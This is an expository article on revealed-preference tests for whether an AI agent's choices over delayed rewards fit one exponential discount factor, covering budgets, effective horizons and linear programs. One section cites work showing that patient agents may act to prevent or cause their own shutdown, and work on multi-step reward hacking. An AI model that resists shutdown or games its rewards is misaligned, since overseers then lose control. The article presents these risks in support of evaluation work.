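# Testing whether an AI agent's choices over delayed rewards fit a single exponential discount factor

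## Discount factors, time consistency and revealed preference

Time discounting means giving a reward less weight the later it arrives. Suppose someone can have $100 today or $110 tomorrow, and takes the $100. Economists describe this choice with a utility function u, which gives the worth of an amount when it arrives, and a discount function D(t), which gives the weight of a reward t steps away, with D(0) = 1. Taking the $100 then means that u(100) ≥ D(1)·u(110). A stream of rewards is worth the sum of D(t)·u(x_t), where x_t is the reward t steps away.

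Paul Samuelson introduced this model in 1937 with an exponential discount function, D(t) = δ^t. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by δ, the discount factor. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, describe how earlier economists had explained patience by a mixture of motives, such as self-restraint, the wish to leave a bequest and the uncertainty of life, and how Samuelson combined them all into a single parameter. Samuelson himself called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people behave this way. The model spread anyway, largely because it was simple and resembled compound interest. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical rewards, uses the same weights, with γ as the symbol for the discount factor.

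Two other discount functions turn up often. The hyperbolic form is 1/(1+kt), where a larger k means a steeper early fall. The quasi-hyperbolic form gives the present a weight of 1 and everything later a weight of βδ^t, so that β (below 1) is an extra penalty on whatever is not immediate. The three differ in how much weight survives one more day of waiting:

| Discount function | Tomorrow's weight relative to today's | Day 31's weight relative to day 30's |
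|---|---|---|
| Exponential, δ = 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.2 | 0.833 | 0.972 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.8, δ = 0.99 | 0.792 | 0.990 |

If utility is proportional to money, waiting a day for the extra $10 is worth it only when this ratio exceeds 100/110, or about 0.909. All three choosers therefore take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. If both payments are moved 30 days later, the exponential chooser still takes the $100, but the other two prefer to wait for the $110. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) uses the same sums and notes that many people reverse their preference in this way.

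For the exponential function, the ratio D(t+1)/D(t) = δ^(t+1)/δ^t = δ for every t. For the hyperbolic function, the ratio is (1+kt)/(1+kt+k), which rises towards 1 as t grows. For the quasi-hyperbolic function, it is βδ at the first step and δ at every later step. Conversely, if D(0) = 1 and the ratio is always δ, then multiplying by δ t times gives D(t) = δ^t, so only exponential functions have a constant ratio.

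An agent can give later rewards a low weight without being impatient. Frederick and colleagues use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later consequence, including doubt about whether it will arrive, and "time preference" for a preference for utility sooner rather than later. An agent that cares equally about all dates but expects each step to be its last with probability 0.01 will choose exactly like an impatient agent with δ = 0.99.

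### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

The hyperbolic chooser in the table plans today to wait for the $110 on day 31, but on day 30 it will presumably take the $100 instead. That prediction rests on an unstated assumption. *Time Consistency* (Halevy, 2015) distinguishes three properties that are easy to confuse.

Suppose the same agent faces three choices. On day 0, it chooses between $100 that day and $110 on day 1. Also on day 0, it chooses between $100 on day 30 and $110 on day 31. On day 30, it chooses between $100 that day and $110 the next day.

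- Stationarity requires the two answers given on day 0 to match. Adding the same delay to both options does not change today's choice.
- Time invariance requires the agent to treat an immediate $100 against $110 a day later the same way on day 0 and on day 30. The calendar date makes no difference.
- Time consistency requires the agent to choose on day 30 what it had chosen for that date on day 0.

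With three answers, any two of these matches imply the third. Halevy's general proof uses indifference between a payment x and a later payment y. Suppose that on date t the agent is indifferent between x after a delay of a and y after a delay of b. By time invariance, on an earlier date s it was indifferent between x at s+a and y at s+b. Stationarity allows t−s to be added to both delays, so on date s it was also indifferent between x at t+a and y at t+b. The agent is therefore indifferent between the same two dated payments on both dates, which is time consistency. The other two cases have similar proofs.

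The term "stationary" can mislead here. *Measuring Time Preferences* (Cohen, Ericson and colleagues, 2019) uses it for a discount function that depends on delay and not on the calendar date, a property Halevy calls time invariance.

If an agent's weights depend only on delay and its utility function does not change, its preferences are time invariant, so they are stationary if and only if they are time consistent. The trade-off between days 30 and 31 is D(31)/D(30) when seen from day 0 and D(1)/D(0) when seen from day 30. A time-consistent agent needs these two ratios to be equal, and the same must hold for every other pair of dates. This requires D(t+1)/D(t) to be the same for every t, which is true only of exponential discounting.

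If the weights can depend on the date itself, agents other than exponential discounters can also be time consistent. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent keeps to its plans in every environment if and only if its weights at each later date are a rescaled copy of its original weights for the remaining dates. One example is an agent that values all rewards equally up to a fixed final step and ignores everything after it. This agent violates stationarity, because delaying both rewards equally can push the larger one past the final step, but it still keeps to its plans. Such agents are not unusual, since many AI agents work in episodes of fixed length.

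Time inconsistency can reduce the reward an agent collects. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that counts only the rewards in the current step and the next. It can collect a prize whenever it likes, and the prize grows as it waits, from 1/2 at once to 2/3 after one step and 3/4 after two. At every step the agent plans to wait once more and then collect, but at the next step the same calculation favours another wait, so it never collects anything. An exponential discounter with δ = 0.9 waits two steps and takes the 3/4.

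In *Time consistency and stationarity*, Schwarz raises an objection to Halevy's result that matters for test design. He imagines someone who likes an occasional glass of wine but not wine every day. She had none yesterday, and she knows she will have some in nine days. She can sensibly want wine today and no wine in ten days. This violates stationarity, though she and her future self agree completely about day ten. Schwarz argues that comparing "X at this date" with "Y at that date" tacitly assumes that preferences are separable across time, so that rewards on neighbouring dates do not matter. Halevy explicitly states that his paper imposes no such restriction, but Schwarz rejects this. Schwarz seems right about the wine. The same assumption is explicit in the discounted sum, and Samuelson conceded that yesterday's wine affects how much one wants wine today. A tester should therefore hold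 the agent's other rewards fixed when moving a pair of options along the calendar.

### Effective horizon

Reinforcement-learning researchers often convert a discount factor δ into a number of steps, which is easier to picture. The weights on rewards at successive steps add up to S = 1 + δ + δ² + …. Everything after the first term equals δS, so S = 1 + δS, and S = 1/(1−δ). This sum is the effective horizon, a rough count of the steps that matter to the agent. It is 10 steps for δ = 0.9 and 100 steps for δ = 0.99.

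The horizon of 1/(1−δ) steps is only a rough measure. With δ = 0.9, the first 10 steps carry about 65% of the total weight, and later steps carry the rest. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, calls 1/(1−δ) the quasi-horizon and uses "effective horizon" for the point that splits the total weight in half, which is about 7 steps for δ = 0.9 and 69 for δ = 0.99. *MONA* (2025), which describes a method for training agents to optimise only a short way ahead, contrasts the gradual decline in weight under exponential discounting with a hard cut-off after a set number of steps, beyond which rewards have no influence.

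Similar discount factors can imply very different horizons. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) converts its agents' factors of 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99 to horizons of 33, 50 and 100 steps before modelling how long training takes to move from one policy to another. The horizon in physical time also depends on the length of a step, so a discount factor quoted without its step length is of little use. In *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine Mode* (2026), a controller that acts every 10 time units and should look 100 units ahead gets a factor of 0.9. If it acted every time unit, it would need a factor of 0.99 to look equally far ahead.

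METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses "time horizon" to mean the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. This is different from the horizon implied by a discount factor.

### Revealed preference

The chooser who took $100 over $110 may discount steeply, or may value the extra $10 very little. We cannot tell which from one choice, because both D and u are unknown. Researchers often assume a formula for u and estimate its parameters along with δ, but the estimate of δ then depends on that formula. A revealed-preference test instead takes a finite list of choices and checks whether any utility function in a stated class could have produced them all.

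The standard data are choices from budgets. An agent might have 100 tokens to divide between two dates, with each token worth $1 now or $1.10 next month, and then face the same task at other interest rates. Each observation records the prices and the stream of payments the agent chose. A utility function rationalises the dataset if, in every observation, the chosen stream has at least as much utility as any other stream the agent could afford. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, point out that without further restrictions any dataset meets this condition, because a constant utility function is indifferent between all streams. The class of allowed utility functions therefore has to exclude constant functions, usually by requiring that more is better.

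Given that requirement, utility maximisation has testable consequences. If the agent chose stream A when it could have afforded B, it revealed A preferred to B, and if B was strictly cheaper, the preference is strict. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) forbids cycles that contain a strict preference. If a chain of revealed preferences runs from A to Z, the agent must not also have revealed Z strictly preferred to A. Any maximiser of an increasing utility function obeys GARP, since otherwise A would have more utility than itself. Sydney Afriat proved the converse in 1967. If a finite set of choices from budgets satisfies GARP, there is a single continuous, increasing and concave utility function that every choice maximises within its budget. Concave means that each extra unit adds no more utility than the one before. A computer can check whether such a function exists by testing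 whether a set of linear inequalities has a solution.

GARP is nonetheless the wrong test for exponential discounting. A hyperbolic discounter who makes all its allocations in one sitting maximises a single fixed function, the sum of u(x_t)/(1+kt), so it always passes GARP. Echenique, Imai and Saito call GARP "too weak" for this purpose in *Testable Implications of Models of Intertemporal Choice*. Suppose a token buys $1 now or $0.90 later, and the agent takes $20 now and $72 later. With positive prices, a single observation cannot violate GARP, because there is no second choice to complete a cycle. Yet no exponential discounter with δ of at most 1 would choose this way. Taking $72 now and $20 later would cost about 94 tokens instead of 100 and be worth at least as much to anyone who does not prefer later rewards, and the agent could spend the leftover tokens on a larger reward. Echenique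 and colleagues supply a stronger axiom that catches such cases for exponentially discounted utility (EDU), the model with one δ and one u.

Their test is nonparametric, meaning that it assumes no formula for u. It does assume that there is one kind of reward, that the utility function is the same at every date, that rewards at different dates don't interact, and that utility is concave. The concavity assumption can make the test stricter. Under Afriat's theorem it adds no restriction, because any data that an increasing utility function can rationalise, a concave one can rationalise too, but this guarantee no longer holds once utility has to take a more specific form. Echenique (2019), in *New Developments in Revealed Preference Theory*, makes this point about choice under risk, where a test that assumes concave utility tests the theory and risk aversion jointly. For choices over time, the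 counterpart of risk aversion is a preference for spreading rewards out, so an agent that prefers one large payment to two halves could discount exponentially and still fail the test. An agent that simply adds up discounted reward won't fail for this reason, because linear utility is concave.

### Why measure an AI agent's discounting

Measuring an agent's discount factor is useful to AI evaluators because an agent that gives later rewards little weight has little reason to give up reward now for influence later. Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, proves that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their own shutdown button, and that more patient agents will sacrifice more to do so. For a gain of 50 units of reward 20 steps away, an agent with δ = 0.9 would give up at most about 6 units now, and one with δ = 0.99 about 41.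 *MONA* reports a related rule of thumb that training with a longer optimisation horizon tends to produce a more powerful system with more potential for multi-step reward hacking, in which the agent collects reward through a sequence of actions its designers did not want. However, Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the leading shutdown arguments need substantial further assumptions before they support fears of catastrophe. For instance, one of Thornley's conditions is that the agent does not care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what follows, and some natural replies reject this condition. A very patient agent that did mind tampering might leave the button alone. A measured discount factor therefore helps estimate how much reward an agent would give up for later influence, but not whether it wants that influence.

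An evaluator with a record of an agent's choices can ask whether one discount factor fits them, whether the agent keeps to its plans when the time comes, and how far ahead it looks. Answering one of these questions may not answer the others. The agent with a fixed final step keeps every plan although no single δ describes it, and of two agents that each fit one δ perfectly, one may look 10 steps ahead and the other 100.

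## Choosing the options to offer the agent

An evaluator can offer an agent choices over delayed rewards in two main formats. In the first, the agent picks one of two single rewards, such as 100 units now or 110 at step 1. In the second, it divides a budget between two dates. Pairs of single rewards are easy to write and can test whether an agent discounts exponentially, even if its utility is not concave, but they don't help measure how far ahead it looks. Budgets can help measure that, but the evaluator has to choose the dates and interest rates more carefully.

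### Pairs of single rewards

The test for single rewards comes from the economist Pawel Dziewulski, who set it out in a discussion paper, *Revealed Time-Preference* (2015), and published it as a journal article in 2018. Suppose the agent takes reward x at step t when it could have had y at step s. An exponential discounter does this only if δ^t·u(x) ≥ δ^s·u(y). Taking logarithms of both sides gives

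log u(x) + t·log δ ≥ log u(y) + s·log δ.

The evaluator knows the amounts and the steps, but not log δ or the value of log u for each amount on offer. Each choice adds one linear inequality in these unknowns. Log u must also be higher for larger amounts, since the agent likes more reward, and log δ must be negative, since it dislikes delay. The choices fit exponential discounting with some utility function exactly when some set of values satisfies all these conditions. A computer can check whether such values exist in the same way as it checks Afriat's inequalities.

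In a familiar pattern, an agent chooses 100 now over 110 at step 1, but 110 at step 31 over 100 at step 30. Let g be log u(110) − log u(100), the gain in log utility from the extra 10, and let c be −log δ, the drop in log utility from one step of delay. The first choice requires g ≤ c and the second requires g ≥ c. Both hold when g = c, so an exponential discounter that is indifferent between the options each time could make both choices. The pattern therefore rules out every exponential discounter only if the agent strictly preferred at least one of the rewards it chose, and a record of choices alone does not show whether it did.

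Moving the later 110 from step 31 to step 32 closes the loophole, because choosing it over 100 at step 30 now requires g ≥ 2c, which contradicts g ≤ c when c is positive. Two questions are enough to detect both the hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic choosers from the earlier table. Both would still wait the two steps, since their weights at step 32 are 0.946 and 0.980 of their weights at step 30, and waiting is better whenever this ratio is above 0.909.

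Dziewulski also gives a condition that one can check by hand. In the modified example, the agent took a 100 and a 110 and turned down a 100 and a 110. The delays of the rewards it took total 32 steps, and those of the rewards it turned down total 31. An exponential discounter subtracts the same c for every step of delay, so it would never accept more total delay for the same rewards. In general, the choices fail if they contain a group in which the rejected rewards are at least as large as the chosen ones (matching smallest with smallest, and so on up), the chosen delays add up to at least as much as the rejected ones, and at least one of these comparisons is strict. Otherwise they pass.

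The same method can test a looser model, which allows any discount function that falls with delay, by replacing t·log δ with a separate unknown, log D(t), for each delay. The modified pair passes this test because a hyperbolic discounter could have produced it. Dziewulski constructs four choices that fail it. The agent takes 20 at step 3 over 10 now, 5 now over 15 at step 3, 15 now over 20 at step 1, and 10 at step 2 over 5 now. Adding the four inequalities cancels every utility term and leaves log D(2) ≥ log D(1), which is impossible for an agent that dislikes delay. The choices rule out a utility function multiplied by a discount function, but some other function of amount and delay together could still rationalise them because they contain no preference cycle.

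How much the test can detect depends heavily on which questions the agent is asked. Dziewulski proves that if one option is the same in every question, the answers can't reveal the form of discounting. This applies to the natural list that always offers 100 now against a later reward and varies only the later reward. As long as the answers are consistent with liking larger and sooner rewards, every discount function fits them with a suitable u. Each answer compares one new option with the fixed one, so it only bounds the utility of the new option's amount, and u can be chosen to satisfy all the bounds.

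Varying both options helps, though perhaps less than expected. Dziewulski examined a 27-question list used in several studies of human patience, in which the smaller reward is always immediate and the amounts and delays vary. Of the about 134 million ways to answer it, only 13,013 are consistent with liking larger and sooner rewards, but 95.7% of those also fit exponential discounting. The share drops to 0.2% if the utility function u must be a power of the amount. Among 178 adults who had answered the list, 146 gave answers consistent with liking larger and sooner rewards, and only 39 gave answers that fit exponential discounting with a power utility function.

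### Why single rewards cannot measure the horizon

Even if an agent's choices pass, we can't infer its horizon from the δ that fits them, because other values of δ could fit them too. Fishburn and Rubinstein (1982) proved this in *Time Preference*. As Manzini and Mariotti (2007) restate the result in their survey *Choice Over Time*, if preferences over single dated rewards satisfy stationarity and a few basic conditions, then any discount factor between 0 and 1 can represent them, given the right utility function.

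The reason takes one line of algebra. For any positive number a,

(δ^t·u(x))^a = (δ^a)^t·u(x)^a.

Raising positive numbers to a positive power keeps them in the same order, so an agent with discount factor δ^a and utility u^a ranks all single rewards exactly as an agent with δ and u does. We can turn δ into any other discount factor δ′ by choosing a = log δ′ / log δ. Here are three agents related in this way.

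| Discount factor | Utility | Value of 100 now | Value of 110 at step 1 | Effective horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | x | 100 | 99 | 10 steps |
| 0.81 | x² | 10,000 | 9,801 | about 5 steps |
| 0.949 | √x | 10 | 9.95 | about 19 steps |

All three agents take the 100, and they would agree on every other pair of single rewards. The horizon consistent with these choices has no upper limit. For example, an agent with δ = 0.999 and utility of roughly x^0.0095 makes the same choices with a horizon of 1,000 steps.

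An evaluator can still use single rewards to learn how the agent trades amount against delay. Manzini and Mariotti point out that, after taking logarithms and rescaling, one can write the agent's rule as v(x) − t ≥ v(y) − s, where v measures each amount in steps of delay. For every agent in the table, v(110) − v(100) is about 0.9, so the extra 10 is worth a wait of about 0.9 steps. If one δ fits the choices, then they all do. This makes the test easier to run, because the evaluator can fix δ at any convenient value and solve only for the utilities.

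The problem disappears if the utility function is known. For example, if u(x) = x, an agent indifferent between 100 now and 110 at step 1 has δ = 100/110. Nothing in the choices confirms that utility is linear, though one might assume it for an agent trained to maximise a discounted sum of rewards.

Choices between single rewards also don't determine the size of a present bias. Raising everything to the power a turns β into β^a, so these choices can show that β is below 1 but not how far below. Dziewulski notes that such choices do restrict the ratio of log β to log δ. For the earlier chooser with β = 0.8 and δ = 0.99, the ratio is about 22, so losing immediacy lowers a reward's value about as much as 22 ordinary steps of delay. Every agent that makes the same choices has the same ratio.

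If the aim is only to test the form of discounting, varying the delay can be more efficient than varying the amount. Ericson and Noor (2015), in *Delay Functions as the Foundation of Time Preference*, fix a smaller and a larger reward and find the delay at which the two are equally good, repeating this for different dates of the smaller reward. An exponential discounter accepts the same extra wait every time. With rewards of 100 and 110 and u(x) = x, the extra wait for δ = 0.9 is 0.9 days, whether the 100 arrives today or on day 30. For the hyperbolic chooser with k = 0.2, it is 0.5 days from today and 3.5 days from day 30. A different utility function would change these waits, but an exponential discounter's wait would still be the same for every date.

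Ericson and Noor tried this on a sample of Americans. For 68% of the people they analysed, they rejected the assumption that a single discount function applies to rewards of every size, in favour of a model with more patience for larger rewards. Most discounting experiments use small stakes, and without that assumption their results may not apply to large ones. An evaluator who wants to know about large stakes should therefore repeat the questions with larger amounts.

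### Rewards at several dates

The equivalence between different values of δ depends on each option's value being a single product, δ^t·u(x). The value of an option that pays out at two dates is a sum, and raising a sum to a power generally gives a different result from raising each term to that power and adding. Two choices involving such options can therefore distinguish agents that no number of single-reward choices could. Suppose the agents in the table can take either 100 now or a divided payment of 50 now and 50 at step 1. The agent with u = x values the divided payment at 95, so it takes the 100. The agent with u = √x values the divided payment at 13.8 and the 100 at 10, so it takes the divided payment. If both halves rise to 60, the agent with u = x values the divided payment at 114 and switches to it, but the agent with u = x² still takes the 100.

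*Delay Aversion* (Benoît and Ok, 2005) states the general result that an exponential discounter's preferences over whole streams of rewards determine δ uniquely. This result assumes a complete record of preferences, whereas a finite list of choices usually leaves a range of possible values for δ, though that range can be useful.

Some reward streams let an evaluator test δ without knowing the shape of u. Suppose an agent can have 1 unit at each of the first five steps or 1 unit at each of the next 95, with nothing at the other steps. The utility gain from 1 unit is the same at every step, so it cancels out and the agent only compares the total weight of the two blocks. With δ = 0.81, the first five steps carry about 65% of all weight, so the agent takes the early block. With δ = 0.9, they carry about 41%, so it takes the later one. If the early block covers ten steps instead of five, the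 agent with δ = 0.9 switches to it, while an agent with δ = 0.949 still takes the later block. An evaluator can move the boundary to find the point that splits the weight in half, which Hutter calls the effective horizon. Ericson and Noor mention a related method by Olea and Strzalecki, which uses annuities to estimate quasi-hyperbolic discounting without estimating utility. Choices between blocks still rely on EDU's assumptions that the utility function is the same at every date and that rewards at different dates do not interact.

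A correct estimate of δ is not enough to predict how much reward an agent will postpone. Benoît and Ok compare two people who divide a fixed sum over time, one with linear utility and a high discount factor, the other with square-root utility and a lower one. For example, if an agent with u = x and δ = 0.99 divides 100 units between now and the next step, without interest, it takes all 100 now. An agent with u = √x and δ = 0.9 takes 55 now and leaves 45 for later. The second agent gives later rewards less weight, but it postpones more because its square-root utility favors even payments.

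### Convex time budgets

*Estimating Time Preferences from Convex Budgets* (Andreoni and Sprenger, 2012) introduced the convex time budget to estimate discounting and the curvature of utility from the same choices. A choice between a sooner and a later payment offers only the two ends of a budget, so the method also lets people choose combinations of the two.

Each of their 97 subjects received 100 tokens in each decision and divided them between a sooner and a later payment. In one decision, a token was worth $0.16 today or $0.20 in 35 days. Someone could take $16 today, $20 later, or a mixture such as $8 today and $10 later. The ratio 0.20/0.16 = 1.25 is the gross interest rate over the delay, written 1 + r. If m is the value of all the tokens at the later date, the possible payments satisfy

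(1 + r)·(sooner payment) + (later payment) = m.

The sooner payment came 0, 7 or 35 days after the experiment, and the later one followed 35, 70 or 98 days after that. Each of the nine date pairs had five budgets, which made 45 decisions. In eight of the pairs, the five budgets covered only four rates, because two budgets had the same rate but different amounts of money. Tokens were worth $0.16 sooner or $0.20 later in one, and $0.20 or $0.25 in the other. The gross rates ran from 1 to 2, or from 0% to about 1,300% a year.

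Andreoni and Sprenger tried to make the payments differ only in timing. Even payments due on the day of the experiment arrived in a campus mailbox, like the later ones. Everyone also received $5 on each of the two dates regardless of their choices, so putting all the tokens on one date didn't spare them from collecting a second payment. An evaluator of AI agents needs similar controls to avoid mistaking doubt about later rewards for impatience.

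To see what a budget can reveal, consider moving a small amount from the sooner payment to the later one. An exponential discounter with concave utility stops when the utility it gives up equals the discounted utility it gains. Echenique and colleagues use this condition as the starting point for their axiom. For a delay of k steps, if the agent takes something at both dates,

u′(sooner payment) = δ^k·(1 + r)·u′(later payment),

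where u′ is the extra utility from one more unit. When δ^k·(1 + r) = 1, the two sides balance at equal payments. At lower interest rates a concave discounter takes at least as much sooner as later, and at higher rates at least as much later as sooner. The rate at which the balance tips therefore reveals δ^k without any formula for u.

Suppose an agent with δ = 0.99 per day and u = √x faces Andreoni and Sprenger's budgets for a payment today and another in 35 days. At a rate of 1.25 it chooses about $9.89 now and $7.64 later. At 1.43 it chooses about $8.20 now and $8.28 later. The later payment is smaller than the sooner one at the first rate and larger at the second, so for any increasing concave utility function, δ^35 must lie between 1/1.43 and 1/1.25. That puts δ between about 0.990 and 0.994 and the horizon between about 99 and 157 days. An agent with δ = 0.99 and u = x would put all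 its tokens on the sooner payment at 1.25 and all on the later one at 1.43, which gives the same range.

This works only if u is concave. An agent with δ = 0.81 and u = x² prefers one large payment to any mixture, so it puts every budget entirely on one date. Each budget is then a choice between two single rewards, and as before, the agent makes the same choices as one with δ = 0.9 and u = x, whose horizon is about twice as long. Budgets alone therefore cannot distinguish the two agents, but the blocks of equal rewards can.

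Andreoni and Sprenger fitted formulas for discounting and utility to their data. They estimated average discount rates of 25% to 35% a year and found no evidence of present bias. A linear program can use the same allocations without assuming a formula for the utility function u. Researchers have since given budget tasks to GPT models.

### Choosing the dates and rates

An evaluator who uses only one start date and one delay cannot distinguish exponential discounting from any other kind, however many interest rates they try. If every budget divides reward between day 0 and day 35, the only discount weight that affects the choices is D(35), and any of the usual discount functions can give D(35) any value between 0 and 1. The three functions below imply the same choices on every such budget and differ only when the same delay starts later.

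| Discount function | Day 35's weight relative to day 0's | Day 70's weight relative to day 35's |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, δ = 0.99 | 0.703 | 0.703 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.01205 | 0.703 | 0.771 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.8, δ = 0.9963 | 0.703 | 0.878 |

Offering the same choices with a second start date directly tests whether the agent discounts exponentially. Andreoni and Sprenger offered the same five pairs of token values for days 0 and 35 as for days 35 and 70. An exponential discounter should divide the tokens the same way both times, unless it is indifferent between several divisions. Using several delays as well tests whether δ^k holds over longer gaps, for instance whether the discount factor over 70 days is the square of the factor over 35 days.

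The delays should roughly match the horizon the evaluator expects to find. The next table gives 1/δ^k, the gross interest rate at which an agent with concave utility is willing to take equal payments at both dates.

| Discount factor | Delay of 1 step | Delay of 10 steps | Delay of 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 2.87 | about 38,000 |
| 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.11 | 2.73 |
| 0.999 | 1.001 | 1.01 | 1.11 |

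A delay about as long as the horizon requires a rate of just under 3. If delays are much shorter, the evaluator has to distinguish tiny differences in rates, and if they are much longer, the agent won't wait at any reasonable rate. If the horizon is completely unknown, the evaluator can locate it before the main test by trying a few widely spaced delays.

The rates should fall on both sides of the expected value, close enough together that some produce interior choices, in which the agent takes something at both dates. Echenique and colleagues advise varying prices enough to avoid corner choices, since some patterns of corner choices fit exponential discounting automatically. Carvalho, Meier and Wang offered interest of 0% to 3% over four or eight weeks, and more than half their subjects made interior choices in all 12 decisions. Corner choices were much more common in Andreoni and Sprenger's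 experiment, though the two experiments differed in more than their rates. An agent with linear utility will choose corners at almost any rate, but closely spaced rates are still useful for testing it because they narrow the range for δ.

The options should also lead the agent to take some reward at the soonest date in some of its choices. Echenique and colleagues prove that if an agent never takes anything immediately, its choices fit quasi-hyperbolic discounting with β of at most 1 if and only if they fit exponential discounting. A β below 1 scales down every later reward equally, so it makes immediate reward more attractive without changing how the agent divides reward among later dates. If an agent with β = 0.8 turns down all immediate reward, an otherwise identical agent with β = 1 would too. In Andreoni and Sprenger's data, more than 82% of the subjects who passed the exponential test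 had never taken anything at the soonest date.

The remedy is to offer low interest rates, so that the agent gives up less later reward for each unit it takes now. For a patient agent, the rates may have to be very low. With linear utility, δ = 0.999 and a delay of 10 steps, the agent takes nothing now at any gross rate above about 1.01. The evaluator should include a rate of 1 and some rates below it, at which a token buys more now than later. If the agent still chooses a larger payment later than now at a rate below 1, as in the earlier example of $20 now and $72 later, its choices do not fit EDU.

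## Running the test on choices from budgets

Once the agent has divided its budgets, the evaluator has a list of rewards, each with a date and a price. Echenique and colleagues turn this list into a linear program, here a set of linear inequalities that standard software can solve. If the inequalities have a solution, some discount factor δ and concave utility function account for every choice, and the software can find the lowest and highest such δ. If they have no solution, no exponential discounter with concave utility would have made all the choices.

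Two choices will serve as an example. The agent makes both at step 0 and has 100 tokens for each.

- In choice A, a token buys 1 unit of reward at step 0 or 1.10 units at step 1. The agent takes 60 units at step 0 and 44 at step 1.
- In choice B, a token buys 1 unit at step 10 or 1.05 units at step 11. The agent takes 40 units at step 10 and 63 at step 11.

If the later reward has a price of 1, as in the earlier budgets, the sooner reward's price is 1.10 in choice A and 1.05 in choice B. The agent takes more of the sooner reward when waiting earns 10%, and more of the later reward when waiting earns only 5%. That looks like a preference for immediate reward, but an exponential discounter with an unusual utility function might do the same. The linear program checks all concave utility functions at once.

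### From choices to inequalities

The program starts from the same balance between dates as before: the last bit of budget must buy the same discounted utility wherever an exponential discounter takes something. One more unit of reward at step t adds δ^t·u′(x) to discounted utility and costs p, so for every positive amount x that the agent takes,

δ^t·u′(x) = λ·p,

where λ is the discounted utility of one more unit of budget. Each choice has its own λ, since an extra unit of budget may be worth less to an agent that already has a large one.

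The evaluator knows x, t and p, but not u′, δ or λ. Echenique and colleagues replace each u′(x) with an unknown positive number v. Concavity requires only that, across all the agent's choices, the v for a larger amount does not exceed the v for a smaller one. For any numbers that meet this requirement, one can draw a marginal utility curve that passes through all of them and never rises. The area under this curve is an increasing, concave utility function. With concave utility, any division that satisfies the equation above is optimal, so this function rationalises the choices.

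Rearranging the equation gives v = λ·p/δ^t. In the example, λ_A and λ_B are the values of λ in the two choices.

| Amount taken | Choice | Step | Price | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | B | 11 | 1 | λ_B/δ^11 |
| 60 | A | 0 | 1.10 | 1.10·λ_A |
| 44 | A | 1 | 1 | λ_A/δ |
| 40 | B | 10 | 1.05 | 1.05·λ_B/δ^10 |

The amounts get smaller from top to bottom, so the values of v must stay the same or rise. The remaining difficulty is that the unknowns multiply and divide one another. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums. For every pair of amounts with x larger than x′, the condition becomes

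log λ + log p − t·log δ ≤ log λ′ + log p′ − t′·log δ,

where the symbols with a prime belong to x′. Adding log δ ≤ 0, which keeps δ at or below 1, completes the program. Its unknowns are log δ and one log λ for each choice, and everything else is data.

Echenique and colleagues keep every log v as a separate unknown, which gives an equivalent test. Keeping them gives 136 unknowns for Andreoni and Sprenger's 45 budgets, and substituting for log v reduces this to 46. The evaluator can also reduce the number of inequalities by sorting the amounts and comparing each distinct amount only with the next smaller one, because these comparisons imply the others.

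Some details matter when writing the code:

- The agent may take nothing at one of the two dates. The equation then becomes an inequality, δ^t·u′(0) ≤ λ·p, but the program can treat the zero like any other amount. Its v is an upper limit on marginal utility at zero, and every larger amount must have a v no higher than that. An agent that took all 100 units at step 0 in choice A would give the same bound on δ as one that took 60 and 44.
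- Equal amounts place no direct restriction on each other, even if their values of v differ, because a concave function can have kinks. The evaluator should round the amounts before sorting them, or a numerical error in the tenth decimal place will add an inequality that does not belong there.
- Dates that a budget does not offer need no unknowns. In their online appendix, Echenique and colleagues treat rewards on those dates as too expensive to buy.
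- The test takes the agent's budget to be whatever it spent. It will not notice if the agent throws tokens away, so the evaluator should either require the agent to allocate all of them or check this separately.

Echenique and colleagues solved the program with a standard Matlab function and published their code in *Data and code for "Testable Implications of Models of Intertemporal Choice"* (2020).

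### Two choices that fail

In choice A in the table, the agent takes 60 now and 44 later. Since 60 is larger than 44, we need 1.10·λ_A ≤ λ_A/δ. Cancelling λ_A gives δ ≤ 1/1.10, or about 0.909. An agent that takes more now, when waiting would earn it 10%, must therefore discount by at least about 9% per step.

The two amounts from choice B give λ_B/δ^11 ≤ 1.05·λ_B/δ^10, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/1.05, or about 0.952. An agent that takes more at the later step when waiting adds only 5% can discount by at most about 5% per step.

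No δ satisfies both conditions, so no concave utility function reconciles the two choices. Moving both dates in choice B by the same number of steps multiplies every v from that choice by the same factor, which a change in λ_B can offset. Exponential discounting therefore gives the same bound whether choice B concerns steps 10 and 11 or steps 1,000 and 1,001.

### The axiom behind the program

Echenique and colleagues also state the test as a condition on the data alone, the Strong Axiom of Revealed Exponentially Discounted Utility (SAR-EDU). It is a version of the idea that people buy more of what is cheaper. Echenique's survey gives the simplest case. If an impatient agent takes more at a later date than at an earlier one, the later reward must have been cheaper. If it takes more at the earlier date, either reward could have been the cheaper one, since impatience might explain the choice.

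Extending this idea to several choices takes care because prices in different choices are not directly comparable. For example, doubling both prices and the budget in choice B would double the price of the 63 units but leave the agent with the same options. In the equations, this problem arises because λ differs between choices. The λ values cancel if each choice supplies as many of the larger amounts as of the smaller ones.

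To state the axiom, we arrange amounts from the data into pairs, with a larger amount x_i and a smaller amount x_i′ in the i-th pair. The two may come from the same choice or from different ones, and we may use a pair more than once. The sequence of pairs is balanced if each choice appears as often among the larger amounts as among the smaller ones. SAR-EDU then requires that

if ∑t_i ≥ ∑t_i′, then ∏(p_i/p_i′) ≤ 1,

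where ∑ adds over the pairs and ∏ multiplies over them. In words, if the larger amounts come at least as late in total as the smaller ones, they must be no more expensive overall.

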